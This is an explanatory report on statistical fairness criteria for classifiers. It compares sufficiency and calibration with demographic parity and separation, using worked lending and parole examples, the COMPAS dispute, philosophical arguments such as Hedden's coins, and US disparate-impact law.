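# Sufficiency as a fairness criterion, and why demographic-parity constraints can conflict with it in classification

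## What sufficiency and demographic parity each require

Sufficiency and demographic parity are two criteria for judging whether a classifier treats different groups of people fairly. A classifier here is a rule that uses facts about a person to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a defendant will be arrested again. Demographic parity requires that the classifier make positive predictions at the same rate in every group. Sufficiency requires that, among people who receive the same prediction, the outcome be equally common in every group. When the outcome is more common in one group than in another, no informative classifier can satisfy both criteria.

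In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) trace close relatives of sufficiency and demographic parity to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers were looking for bias in educational and employment tests. Computer scientists later rediscovered this work and added to it, and the literature now has dozens of criteria with overlapping names. The chapter sorts them into three families: demographic parity (which it calls independence), sufficiency, and separation. Separation concerns error rates, and readers often mistake it for sufficiency.

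### The three criteria on one table

For example, a lender might test a scoring model on 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 from each of two groups. The *group*, A, is the attribute that defines the groups being compared, such as sex or race. The *outcome*, Y, is the recorded fact to predict: 1 if the borrower repaid, 0 if not. The model gives each borrower a *score*, R, here either high or low. The lender bases its *decision*, Ŷ, on the score, approving loans for high scorers and rejecting low scorers.

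| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers (selected) | 500 | 200 |
| of whom repaid | 400 | 160 |
| of whom did not repay | 100 | 40 |
| Low scorers (rejected) | 500 | 800 |
| of whom repaid | 100 | 160 |
| of whom did not repay | 400 | 640 |
| Base rate (π) | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Selection rate (μ) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group whose outcome is positive, and the *selection rate* is the share that receives a positive decision. "Positive" means only "coded 1". In criminal justice the positive outcome is usually the bad one, a new arrest, which often causes confusion when people apply an example from one field to another.

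**Demographic parity** holds when the prediction is statistically independent of the group. In symbols, R ⊥ A for a score, where ⊥ stands for "is independent of". For a yes-or-no decision this comes down to equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

The lender's rule fails demographic parity because it selects half of Group 1 and a fifth of Group 2. Analysts usually report the gap as a difference (here 0.30) or a ratio (here 0.40). Neither figure depends on repayment, so analysts can compute both before any loan falls due.

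**Separation** holds when the prediction is independent of the group among people with the same outcome (R ⊥ A given Y). For decisions, both the true positive rate (the share of repayers whom the lender selects) and the false positive rate (the share of non-repayers whom the lender selects) must match across groups. The rule also fails separation. It selects 400 of the 500 repayers in Group 1 but only 160 of the 320 in Group 2, and 20% of the non-repayers in Group 1 but about 6% in Group 2.

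**Sufficiency** turns the last condition round. The outcome must be independent of the group among people with the same prediction: Y ⊥ A given R. Written out for a score, the requirement is that for every value r

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 2)

For select-or-reject decisions, sufficiency requires two rates to be equal across groups. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected people whose outcome is positive. The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of rejected people whose outcome is positive, and 1 minus the FOR is the negative predictive value (NPV). Under the lender's rule, the PPV is 400/500 in Group 1 and 160/200 in Group 2, both 0.8. The FOR is 100/500 in Group 1 and 160/800 in Group 2, both 0.2, so the rule satisfies sufficiency exactly. The criterion is called sufficiency because once the lender knows a borrower's score, learning the borrower's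 group adds nothing to the forecast.

### Which way the condition runs

Separation and sufficiency use the same four counts in each group, but separation compares the groups' predictions for people with the same outcome, while sufficiency compares the groups' outcomes for people with the same prediction. In Group 1, the share of repayers who were selected and the share of selected borrowers who repaid are both 400/500, because the group has 500 repayers and 500 selected borrowers. In Group 2, the first share is 160/320 and the second is 160/200.

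The two quantities reflect different people's concerns. A borrower who would have repaid wants to know how likely the rule was to reject such a person, while the lender wants to know how many approved loans will default. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) describes the split in roughly these terms, with sufficiency as the decision maker's point of view and the other two criteria as that of the person under evaluation. However, borrowers also have an interest in whether a "low" score means the same thing for everyone.

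A rule can satisfy separation but violate sufficiency, as a parole example shows. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) imagine 1,000 women, half of whom fail on parole, and a rule that correctly identifies 60% of those who fail and 60% of those who succeed. They then imagine 1,500 men, with the same number of successes but twice as many failures. The rule also correctly identifies 60% of each group among the men, so separation holds. Sufficiency fails because the predictions are not equally reliable for women and men. When the rule predicts success, it is wrong for 40% of the women and 57% of the men. When it predicts failure, it is wrong for 40% of the women and 25% of the men.

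Berk and colleagues call the quantities behind separation "conditional procedure" accuracy and those behind sufficiency "conditional use" accuracy, because someone using a risk assessment has only the prediction to rely on. The labels never became widely used, but the reasoning is sound, since nobody knows the outcome when the decision is made.

Equal overall accuracy is a different requirement again. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that turn out right, and one can write it as a weighted average of the two predictive values:

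accuracy = μ × PPV + (1 − μ) × NPV

Accuracy is an average of PPV and NPV, weighted by the shares of people selected and rejected, and sufficiency allows those shares to differ between groups. In the lender's table, accuracy is 0.80 in both groups only because PPV and NPV are both 0.8, so the weights do not matter. Suppose instead that 90% of selected borrowers and 30% of rejected borrowers repay in both groups. Sufficiency still holds, but accuracy is now 0.80 in Group 1 and 0.74 in Group 2.

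Separation does not guarantee equal accuracy either. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example with two groups of 50 people, with 40 positive outcomes in the first and 10 in the second. The classifier correctly identifies every positive and wrongly flags a fifth of the negatives in each group. The error rates match, but accuracy is 0.96 in the first group and 0.84 in the second.

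Equal accuracy does not guarantee the other criteria either. The lender's rule has equal accuracy but fails separation. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which a classifier is right about five of eight applicants in each group, but its predictive values differ. The parole rule shows the same pattern on a larger scale, with 60% accuracy for both sexes. Accuracy counts wrongful rejections and wrongful selections together, so it can be equal even when one group suffers mostly wrongful rejections and another mostly wrongful selections.

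### Calibration and predictive parity

Two neighbours of sufficiency often go by its name. Group calibration requires that a score be readable as a probability in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

If the lender's model gave high scorers 0.8 and low scorers 0.2, it would be calibrated in both groups. If it gave them 0.9 and 0.4 instead, it would not be calibrated, since only 80% of the people given 0.9 repay. It would still satisfy sufficiency, because people given the same number repay at the same rate in both groups.

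Group calibration therefore implies sufficiency. Conversely, Barocas and colleagues prove that one can always relabel a sufficient score to make it calibrated. The relabelling replaces each score r with the share of positive outcomes among people in one group who have that score. Sufficiency guarantees that this share is the same in every group, so a single relabelling works for all of them. This is why many authors treat the two as interchangeable. The terms can still be confusing, because Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines a "well-calibrated" score by the condition that this report calls sufficiency.

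Neither property makes a score useful. A model that gave every member of Group 1 the score 0.50 and every member of Group 2 the score 0.32 would be perfectly calibrated by group, but the lender would learn nothing about any borrower beyond their group. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) describe this kind of score as a pathological case in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*.

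Predictive parity, in Chouldechova's sense, requires only equal PPV. It is weaker than sufficiency because it ignores the people the rule rejects. If 320 of Group 2's 800 low scorers in the lender's table repaid instead of 160, PPV would still be 0.8 in both groups, so predictive parity would hold. But 40% of the rejected borrowers in Group 2 would have repaid, against 20% in Group 1, so sufficiency would fail. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, however, Benger and Ligett (2026) use "predictive parity" to mean equality of both PPV and FOR, which for decisions is full sufficiency.

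A claim of sufficiency can concern either the score or the decision. The two are equivalent when the score has only two values, as in the lender's table, but they can differ when it has three or more. Suppose a calibrated score takes the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the lender selects everyone above 0.5. Group 1 has 400 people at 0.9 and 100 at 0.6, while Group 2 has 100 at each; everybody else scores 0.2. Among those selected, 84% repay in Group 1 and 75% in Group 2. Each score implies the same repayment rate in both groups, but the overall rates differ because the selected people in Group 1 have a different mix of scores from those in Group 2. By contrast, if a score satisfies demographic parity or separation, any single threshold on it does too, as Benger and Ligett note.

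The general definition of sufficiency applies unchanged to outcomes with more than two classes, but researchers are still working out how to measure departures from it. Grazioso and colleagues knew of no earlier treatment beyond the binary case. They propose that, for every class k, the share of people predicted to be in k who truly belong there should be equal across groups. With two classes, this means equal PPV and NPV, and therefore full sufficiency, but with three it is a weaker condition, as they acknowledge, because it ignores which class the misclassified people actually belong to. If 80% of predicted graduates do graduate in each of two groups, the measure shows no disparity, even if the remaining 20% all dropped out in one group and are all still enrolled in the other.

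### Measuring a violation

Real classifiers seldom satisfy any of these criteria exactly, so researchers need a number for how far off they are. For decisions, Shui, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Representation Learning through Implicit Path Alignment*, define the sufficiency gap between two groups as half the sum of the differences in predictive value:

gap = ½ ( |PPV₁ − PPV₂| + |NPV₁ − NPV₂| )

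It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 for the lender's original table. In the altered version, where rejected borrowers in Group 2 repay twice as often as those in Group 1, it is ½ (0 + 0.2) = 0.1. In this report, "sufficiency gap" means this quantity unless stated otherwise.

Liu and colleagues needed a measure for scores with many values and built it differently:

E [ | E[Y | R] − E[Y | R, A] | ]

The expected deviation from sufficiency is the average, over everyone in the population, of the absolute difference between the share of positive outcomes among all people with the same score as a given person and the share among those who also belong to that person's group. It weights each group by its size and compares it with the pooled population, whereas the measure for decisions compares the groups with each other.

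The two measures can give very different values for the same predictions. Under the parole rule, the predictive values for men and women differ by 0.15 for predicted failures and by about 0.17 for predicted successes, so the gap for decisions is 0.16. The same yes-or-no prediction can also be treated as a score with two values. Among predicted failures, 60% of women and 75% of men fail, against 69% overall. Among predicted successes, 40% of women and 57% of men fail, against 50% overall. Each person's group is at most 0.10 from the pooled rate, and the average distance over all 2,500 people, the expected deviation, is 0.08, half the gap for decisions. If there were only 100 women, with the same rates, the expected deviation would drop to 0.02 because women would make up less of the total, while the gap for decisions would stay at 0.16.

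Thresholding, by contrast, can increase the measured violation. The three-valued score above is calibrated in both groups, so its expected deviation is zero, but the decisions made from it have a gap of 0.045. Formulas also vary. The online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* uses the larger of the PPV and NPV differences instead of their average. For the parole rule, the larger difference is 0.17. A gap of 0.05 in one paper may therefore be a worse violation than a gap of 0.10 in another, and figures can be ranked against each other only if they were computed by the same formula on the same kind of prediction.

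## The case for sufficiency

Defenders of sufficiency usually start with the person who has to act on a prediction. Suppose a score of 0.8 goes with an 80% repayment rate in one group and a 60% rate in another. A loan officer who knows this has good reason to discount the second group's scores, and so to treat applicants with the same score differently because of their group. Sufficiency removes that reason by requiring that the same score go with the same repayment rate in both groups.

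Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, collects versions of this argument from philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, many of whom write that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. Pleiss and colleagues, one of the groups Hu quotes, warned in 2017 that a risk tool not calibrated by race might give judges an incentive to consider race when they read its output. On this view, sufficiency protects people from unequal treatment by whoever uses the score, and the user need only take the number at face value.

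### From college admissions to COMPAS

The idea is older than machine learning. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, examined whether the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which American colleges used in admissions, was biased by race. Cleary counted a test as biased for a subgroup if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for members of that subgroup. The study sampled Black and White students at three integrated colleges and compared the regression lines predicting each group's performance from test scores. If both groups share one line, a given score predicts the same average performance for either group. The lines did not differ significantly at two eastern colleges. They did differ at a college in the southwest, where the test overpredicted Black students' performance and so, by Cleary's definition, was slightly biased in their favour.

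Cleary (1968) followed the report with a journal article on predicting college grades, and researchers now call the rule the Cleary criterion. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as graduation, a shared line amounts to sufficiency of the test score, because the average of a 0-or-1 outcome is the share of positives. For grades, the rule is somewhat weaker than sufficiency because it compares only averages. In both cases, the rule can hold even if one group scores lower on the test, which is the difference that demographic parity measures.

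The same reasoning returned fifty years later in a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from a questionnaire that does not ask about race. Courts in many American states use it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants, and that it more often mislabelled White defendants as low risk. Northpointe (now equivant), which makes COMPAS, analysed ProPublica's data and rejected the charge of racial bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* defended the tool on grounds of "accuracy equity and predictive parity", meaning that a high-risk label was about as reliable for Black defendants as for White ones. Flores and colleagues added that at each COMPAS score roughly the same percentage of Black and White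 defendants went on to reoffend, as Hedden (2021) recounts in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*.

These findings are compatible. ProPublica compared defendants with the same outcome, as separation requires, while Northpointe and Flores compared defendants with the same prediction. Northpointe's defence may satisfy a judge deciding how far to trust a high-risk label, but not a defendant who received one and would not have reoffended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry credits the dispute with starting much of the current literature.

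### Why accurate scores tend to satisfy it

Sufficiency is also compatible with perfect accuracy. A classifier that predicted every outcome correctly would satisfy it, because everyone it selected would turn out positive and everyone it rejected would turn out negative. The same classifier would fail demographic parity whenever base rates differed between groups, since it would select each group at its base rate.

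No real classifier is perfect, but the point carries over to the best score that anyone could build from the available facts. If X stands for the facts about a person, that score is the true share of positive outcomes among people with the same facts and the same group:

f*(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a]

Liu and colleagues call this the calibrated Bayes score. In every group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 have positive outcomes, so the score satisfies both calibration and sufficiency.

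Their main theorem extends this to scores that are merely close to the best one. The *risk* of a score, L(f), is its average loss over the population, where the loss is the measure of error that training minimises, such as the squared difference between score and outcome. The *excess risk* is L(f) − L*, where L* is the risk of the calibrated Bayes score. Liu and colleagues prove that

expected deviation from sufficiency ≤ 4 √( (L(f) − L*) / κ )

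The constant κ describes how steeply the loss rises as a score moves away from its target. The loss must be at least κ times the squared distance between them. For squared error, κ is 1. For logistic loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, it is 2/log 2, or about 2.9 if the loss is in bits. The bound also applies to calibration error.

The proof rests on the fact that a small excess risk forces a score to lie close to the calibrated Bayes score for most people. More exactly, the average squared distance between the two is at most the excess risk divided by κ. Now take everyone in one group who has the same score. The share of them with a positive outcome equals the average of the calibrated Bayes score among them, so on average that share cannot be far from the score itself. The same holds for the pooled population. If the group's share and the pooled share both lie near the score,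 they must lie near each other, and the distance between them is what the expected deviation measures. The square root appears because excess risk controls a squared distance. (Followed through, these steps give a factor of 2, which is tighter than the 4 in the theorem.)

The theorem gives only a loose guarantee. With squared error, an excess risk of 0.0001 caps the deviation at 0.04, but an excess risk of 0.01 caps it only at 0.4, a very large violation. The cap for a single group also rises as the group gets smaller, and is five times the overall cap for a group that makes up 1% of the population. Liu and colleagues construct cases in which no learning method can bring the deviation below the order of 1/√n with n training examples, so the square root is unavoidable in the worst case.

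Excess risk can come from too little data or too simple a model, and developers can reduce both. It can also arise because the model's inputs neither include the group nor reveal it. Suppose the lender in the earlier table had no information about the applicants and could not use their group. The best available score would be 0.41 for everyone, which differs from each group's repayment rate by 0.09 however many past loans the lender studies.

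For demographic parity the relationship runs the other way. The calibrated Bayes score averages 0.50 in a group whose base rate is 0.50 and 0.32 in a group whose base rate is 0.32. Its group averages are therefore exactly as far apart as the base rates, and a score close to it can narrow the distance only slightly. In the companion result, Liu and colleagues prove that

spread of average scores ≥ spread of base rates − 2 √( (L(f) − L*) / κ )

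where "spread" means the average distance of the groups' figures from the overall figure. The lender's two base rates each lie 0.09 from the overall rate of 0.41. With squared error and an excess risk of 0.0001, the average scores must still lie at least 0.07 from the overall average. Conversely, a score with equal averages in both groups must have an excess risk of at least 0.002. The result concerns average scores, and selection rates depend also on where the lender puts the threshold.

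### Ordinary training on two datasets

To test this in practice, Liu and colleagues fitted logistic regressions with no fairness term, using 80% of each dataset for training. The first dataset, Adult, has 14 facts about each of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. When the model could use sex and race, its scores were close to calibrated for both. Without them, calibration was only slightly worse, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. The intervals also overlapped in most or all of the range when the researchers grouped people by age, education, type of employer, weekly hours, or race and sex combined. As the training set grew, the expected deviation from sufficiency by race fell towards zero, but the violation of separation did not shrink. When the researchers removed features, the model's loss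 and its deviation from sufficiency rose.

The second dataset covers 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and comes from the data behind ProPublica's article. The task is to predict from seven features whether a person will reoffend within two years. The deviation by race again fell with more training data, while the separation gap levelled off at 0.05. The deviation by sex started at about 0.03 and stayed there.

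The Adult results are more convincing than the Broward results. A fifth of the Broward data is about 1,440 people, so if they were spread evenly over ten score bands and two groups, each cell would hold about 70. A 95% interval around a rate of one half would then extend some 12 percentage points on either side, and two such intervals can overlap even when the true rates are far apart. Noise also keeps an average of absolute differences above zero even when the true rates are equal, so the 0.03 by sex may not reflect a real deviation. Both experiments used one simple kind of model, and nobody can check directly whether another model meets the theorem's condition, because the excess risk depends on an unknown best score.

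If ordinary training tends to produce sufficiency, a company that reports a small violation has mostly shown that it trained its model competently. Liu and colleagues accept this and conclude that calibration is an appropriate fairness standard only for someone who already expects unconstrained training on enough data to be fair.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden offers a philosophical argument that does not depend on how models are trained. He asks whether a perfectly fair predictor can violate each of eleven statistical criteria. If one can, then fairness cannot require that criterion.

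In the example, each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to Room A or Room B. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No predictor could be more accurate, and this one does not use the room. The table shows one possible arrangement, with the coins landing heads in exactly the proportions given by their labels.

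| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| False negative rate | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| PPV | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| NPV | 0.875 | 0.60 |

Demographic parity, separation, equal PPV and equal NPV all fail, even though the base rates are equal. The sufficiency gap for the decisions is about 0.21. Of the eleven criteria, only calibration within groups cannot fail here, because a coin labelled 0.6 has the same chance of heads in either room. The argument therefore supports sufficiency for scores but counts against requiring it for decisions. Hedden adds that fairness may require only sufficiency of the score, and that calibration's additional requirement is a matter of accuracy.

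Hedden concludes that calibration is the only one of the eleven criteria that might be necessary for fairness, and that it is probably not enough, since fairness may also require a predictor to ignore group membership. These two requirements would conflict if the coins had no labels, but every coin in Room A had a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in Room B a 0.3 chance, because only a predictor that used the room could be calibrated. Hedden would then give up the requirement to ignore the group. If a fair predictor harms a disadvantaged group, Hedden would first look for remedies elsewhere, such as in tax policy or in how officials act on the scores, though changing the predictor may sometimes be the best option available.

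### Replies to Hedden

Hedden acknowledges that room membership is random and has no history of oppression behind it. Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi stress this difference in a paper summarised by Hertweck (2023) in *People are not coins*. According to the paper's subtitle, morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label is a fact about that coin, whereas a borrower's score comes from the records of other people who resemble the borrower. A single counterexample can refute the claim that every fair predictor must satisfy separation or demographic parity, but it leaves open whether fairness requires a lender or a court to satisfy one of them.

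Other critics doubt that fairness requires calibration. Hu describes an example from Eva (2022) in which an algorithm scores young and old drivers for risk. Among drivers with a score of 1/20, the true risk is 3/80 for the young and 1/40 for the old, so the score overstates the risk of old drivers more than that of young ones. Among drivers with a score of 1/10, the error favours the old, and the two errors offset each other. Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to both age groups, and proposes that differences between groups' average scores should match the differences between their base rates. Hu finds this unattractive, because an old driver whose score is too harsh gains nothing from another old driver's lenient score.

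In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary decisions such as hiring, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* makes a similar argument, but only for cases where calibration fails because base rates differ. The comparison is suggestive, but people may tolerate uncalibrated hiring simply because hardly anyone measures its calibration.

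Hu's own objection is to the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and calibration in some groupings does not guarantee it in others. Hu gives an example in which everyone has a score of 8. The rate of positive outcomes is 80% for both Black and white people, and for both 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white 20-year-old woman. Given her score, her chance of a positive outcome is 80% based on her race or age alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, and 70% based on all three. Philosophers call the question of which figure to use the reference class problem, and calibration by race does not solve it. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated in every possible grouping, because for any other predictor one can define a group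 made up of the people it gets wrong.

A defender could make a narrower claim, that a judge who knows only a person's score and race has no reason to adjust the score for race. That claim is true, but it can stop holding when the judge knows more about the person. In Hu's table, Black women with a score of 8 have a 70% rate and white women a 65% rate, so race becomes informative again once the judge also knows the person's sex. The Adult results suggest that ordinary training can come close to calibration in many groupings at once, which reduces the problem in practice but does not remove it. Hu leaves open that calibration might have some other justification.

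Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration to a condition called Spanning, which keeps some of calibration's attractions and, unlike calibration, can be satisfied together with separation in nontrivial cases. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues by contrast that equal predictive values are the single formal test of a fair procedure, and treats the burdens on individuals and the overall distribution of benefits as separate questions of distributive justice. Hedden's coin predictor lacks equal predictive values, so Hedden and Hinsch defend the same intuition but disagree about what has to be equal. Hinsch might reply that the coin example is irrelevant, since on Hinsch's view an algorithm becomes fair or unfair only as part of a social practice.

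### Whether sufficiency is too weak

A poor score can satisfy sufficiency, and the model that gives everyone their group's average is only the extreme case. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that the best score based on group membership and any subset of the other features is calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to calibration on these grounds in their 2018 review, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, since a lender can ignore informative features, to the disadvantage of one group, and still produce calibrated scores.

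For example, suppose that "high scorer" in the lender's table from the earlier section means living in the north of the city, where 80% of borrowers in both groups repay, and "low scorer" means living in the south, where 20% do. The lender approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, which satisfies sufficiency. Now suppose the lender also has income records that would identify every borrower who will repay. If it used them, it would still approve 500 people in Group 1, but it would approve 320 in Group 2 instead of 200. No check of predictive values would reveal that ignoring income reduces the total number of loans to Group 2 but not to Group 1.

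Defenders can reply that sufficiency was meant only as a necessary condition for fairness, and Hedden says so. A test of accuracy would catch this lender, because the score based on neighbourhood is far less accurate than one based on income. Liu and colleagues' theorem derives sufficiency from accuracy but does not establish the converse, so an auditor needs to check both. Accuracy is harder to audit, though. An auditor can compute predictive values from the lender's own records, but needs the facts that the lender left out to show that a better score was possible. Lazar and Stone make the possibility of a better score part of their account of fairness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for others.

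A careless or hostile lender could also satisfy demographic parity, by approving the same share of each group by lottery. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore argue that neither parity criterion should constrain decisions. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying the same cut-off to everyone. Hedden explains that fairness on this view concerns the marginal cases, so the least promising woman an employer accepts should be exactly as promising as the least promising man it accepts. Selection rates and predictive values also depend on people far from the cut-off, which is why they differ so much between Hedden's two rooms even though the predictor treats equal coins equally. A lender who followed Corbett-Davies and Goel's advice would usually produce a score that came close to satisfying sufficiency, even without aiming for it. However, the advice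 assumes that the lender is predicting the right outcome. The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted the wrong one, patients' medical costs instead of how ill they were.

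## The case for demographic parity

An auditor who checks sufficiency compares predictions with recorded outcomes and need not ask why outcomes differ between groups. Supporters of demographic parity think the reasons matter. Suppose borrowers in one group repay less often because banks long refused mortgages to their parents and employers kept them out of well-paid jobs. A lender with an accurate score will approve a smaller share of that group. Its decisions will pass on a disadvantage it did not create, because the applicants it turns down will find it harder to build the savings and credit history that would have raised their scores.

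### Base rates with a history

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) formalize this argument in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They distinguish the qualities a decision-maker wants to know, such as a borrower's reliability, from the features on record. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so anyone who relies on the records must assume something about how the two are related. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records reflect the qualities with little distortion. The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in those qualities, even if their records differ.

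Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, state both assumptions for a predicted outcome. If Y is the recorded outcome and Y′ the true one, then

what you see is what you get: Y′ = Y

we're all equal: Y′ ⊥ A

In their example, the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. Both groups reoffend equally often, but a model trained on arrests would probably rate the group arrested more often as more dangerous, and its members would tend to serve longer sentences. If the groups are equal, perfect knowledge of Y′ would lead to equal selection rates, so any gap comes from errors in the records or the model.

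The argument from injustice also applies when the records are accurate. Group 2's borrowers may really default more often because discrimination left them with lower incomes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, offer a test that covers this case too. They call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a classifier that reproduced every recorded outcome would satisfy it, because a model can then satisfy the metric while leaving existing inequality as it is. Sufficiency and separation are bias preserving, while demographic parity, which a perfect classifier can fail, is "bias transforming". They argue that European non-discrimination law aims to reduce existing disadvantage as well as prevent new discrimination, so anyone who uses a bias-preserving metric where inequality already exists should have to justify treating the status quo as neutral.

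This is a good reason to doubt that sufficiency is enough for fairness, but a weaker reason to think that equal selection rates are the right correction. As Yeom and Tschantz point out, Y′ usually cannot be measured, so we cannot tell from the data which assumption is true. Both may be false. Young borrowers may repay less often than older ones partly because they have had less time to save, and a lender that equalised approval rates by age would then correct for more than injustice.

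### Sharing out opportunities

Another argument for parity, which does not depend on why base rates differ, is that each group should receive its share of the jobs, loans and university places that institutions hand out, whatever the current predictions. *Group Fairness Metrics* accordingly treats a difference in selection rates as a measure of potential "allocation harm" when a positive prediction brings a resource.

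The argument is strongest where people become qualified by being selected. A first job gives a worker a record that later employers can check. If employers seldom hire from a group, its members have few such records and less reason to invest in training, so later predictions about them will also be unfavourable. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2018) models this loop mathematically. Firms in the model must hire from each group at equal rates for temporary jobs, but may choose freely among workers for permanent ones. The temporary jobs let members of the disadvantaged group build reputations, which also improve the group's reputation. Under certain conditions, this constraint, which need not be permanent, leads the market to a state that is better for some people, and worse for nobody, than the one it would reach if firms ignored group membership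 or used it to predict performance.

Hu and Chen's result is theoretical, and it supports parity at the entrance to a career more than at every later promotion. The argument also applies only to predictions that distribute a benefit. Few people, for example, would want a cancer test to flag men and women at the same rate if the cancer were more common in one sex.

### Checking without outcomes

The practical case for parity is that a lender can check it without outcome data. Once the lender in the earlier table starts using its rule, it learns whether the 700 people it approved repay, but not whether the 1,300 people it rejected would have. It can therefore estimate PPV but not the false omission rate, so it cannot check sufficiency. Parity requires only selection rates, which are available on the day of the decision. Even for approved applicants, outcomes can take a long time to observe.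 Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give the example of a bank predicting whether applicants will pay back a mortgage in time, perhaps over ten years. They say many legal and professional frameworks adopted parity because it needs no reliable record of outcomes.

The same example shows that a model can satisfy parity while selecting no better than chance. The bank has 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom do. Its model shortlists 30% of each group, so parity holds. But the shortlisted workers in each group repay only at that group's base rate, so the bank would have done as well by drawing names at random from each group. Bargh and colleagues recommend that anyone who relies on parity first find out whether base rates differ, which requires outcome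 data for at least a sample. A lack of outcome data is a good reason to monitor selection rates, but it does not make equal rates the right target.

### The four-fifths rule

Regulators were comparing selection rates long before computer scientists took up the idea. In 1978 four US government bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer hires 60 of 200 male applicants and 21 of 100 female applicants. The rates are 30% and 21%, and the ratio is

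0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

The employer falls below the threshold and would have needed to hire 24 women to reach it. The rule is only a rough guide. If an employer accepts 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84, which is above the threshold, although the second group is rejected four times as often. Acceptance rates of 2% and 1% give a ratio of 0.50, which is below the threshold, although they differ by only one percentage point. The guidelines therefore let agencies also consider statistical significance and the number of people involved.

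New York City reused the ratio in Local Law 144 of 2021, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool.

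Machine learning researchers turned parity from a warning sign into a training objective. Calders and Verwer (2010) measured discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, and proposed three ways to modify a simple probabilistic classifier to remove it. They were concerned that the past decisions used as training data might be discriminatory. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel et al., 2013) applied the parity requirement earlier, to the data given to the classifier. Its method describes each person in terms of a set of prototypes, and pushes both groups towards the same distribution over the prototypes while keeping as much other information as possible. A later user could then train any classifier on these descriptions and get roughly equal selection rates.

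### A legal trigger and a training target

In US employment law, a low ratio prompts an inquiry. This is based on the doctrine of disparate impact, which allows workers to challenge a practice that is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on one group. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high-school education or passing a general intelligence test, which disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, though neither requirement was significantly related to job performance. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act.

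*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, describes three steps in a disparate-impact claim that reaches trial. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

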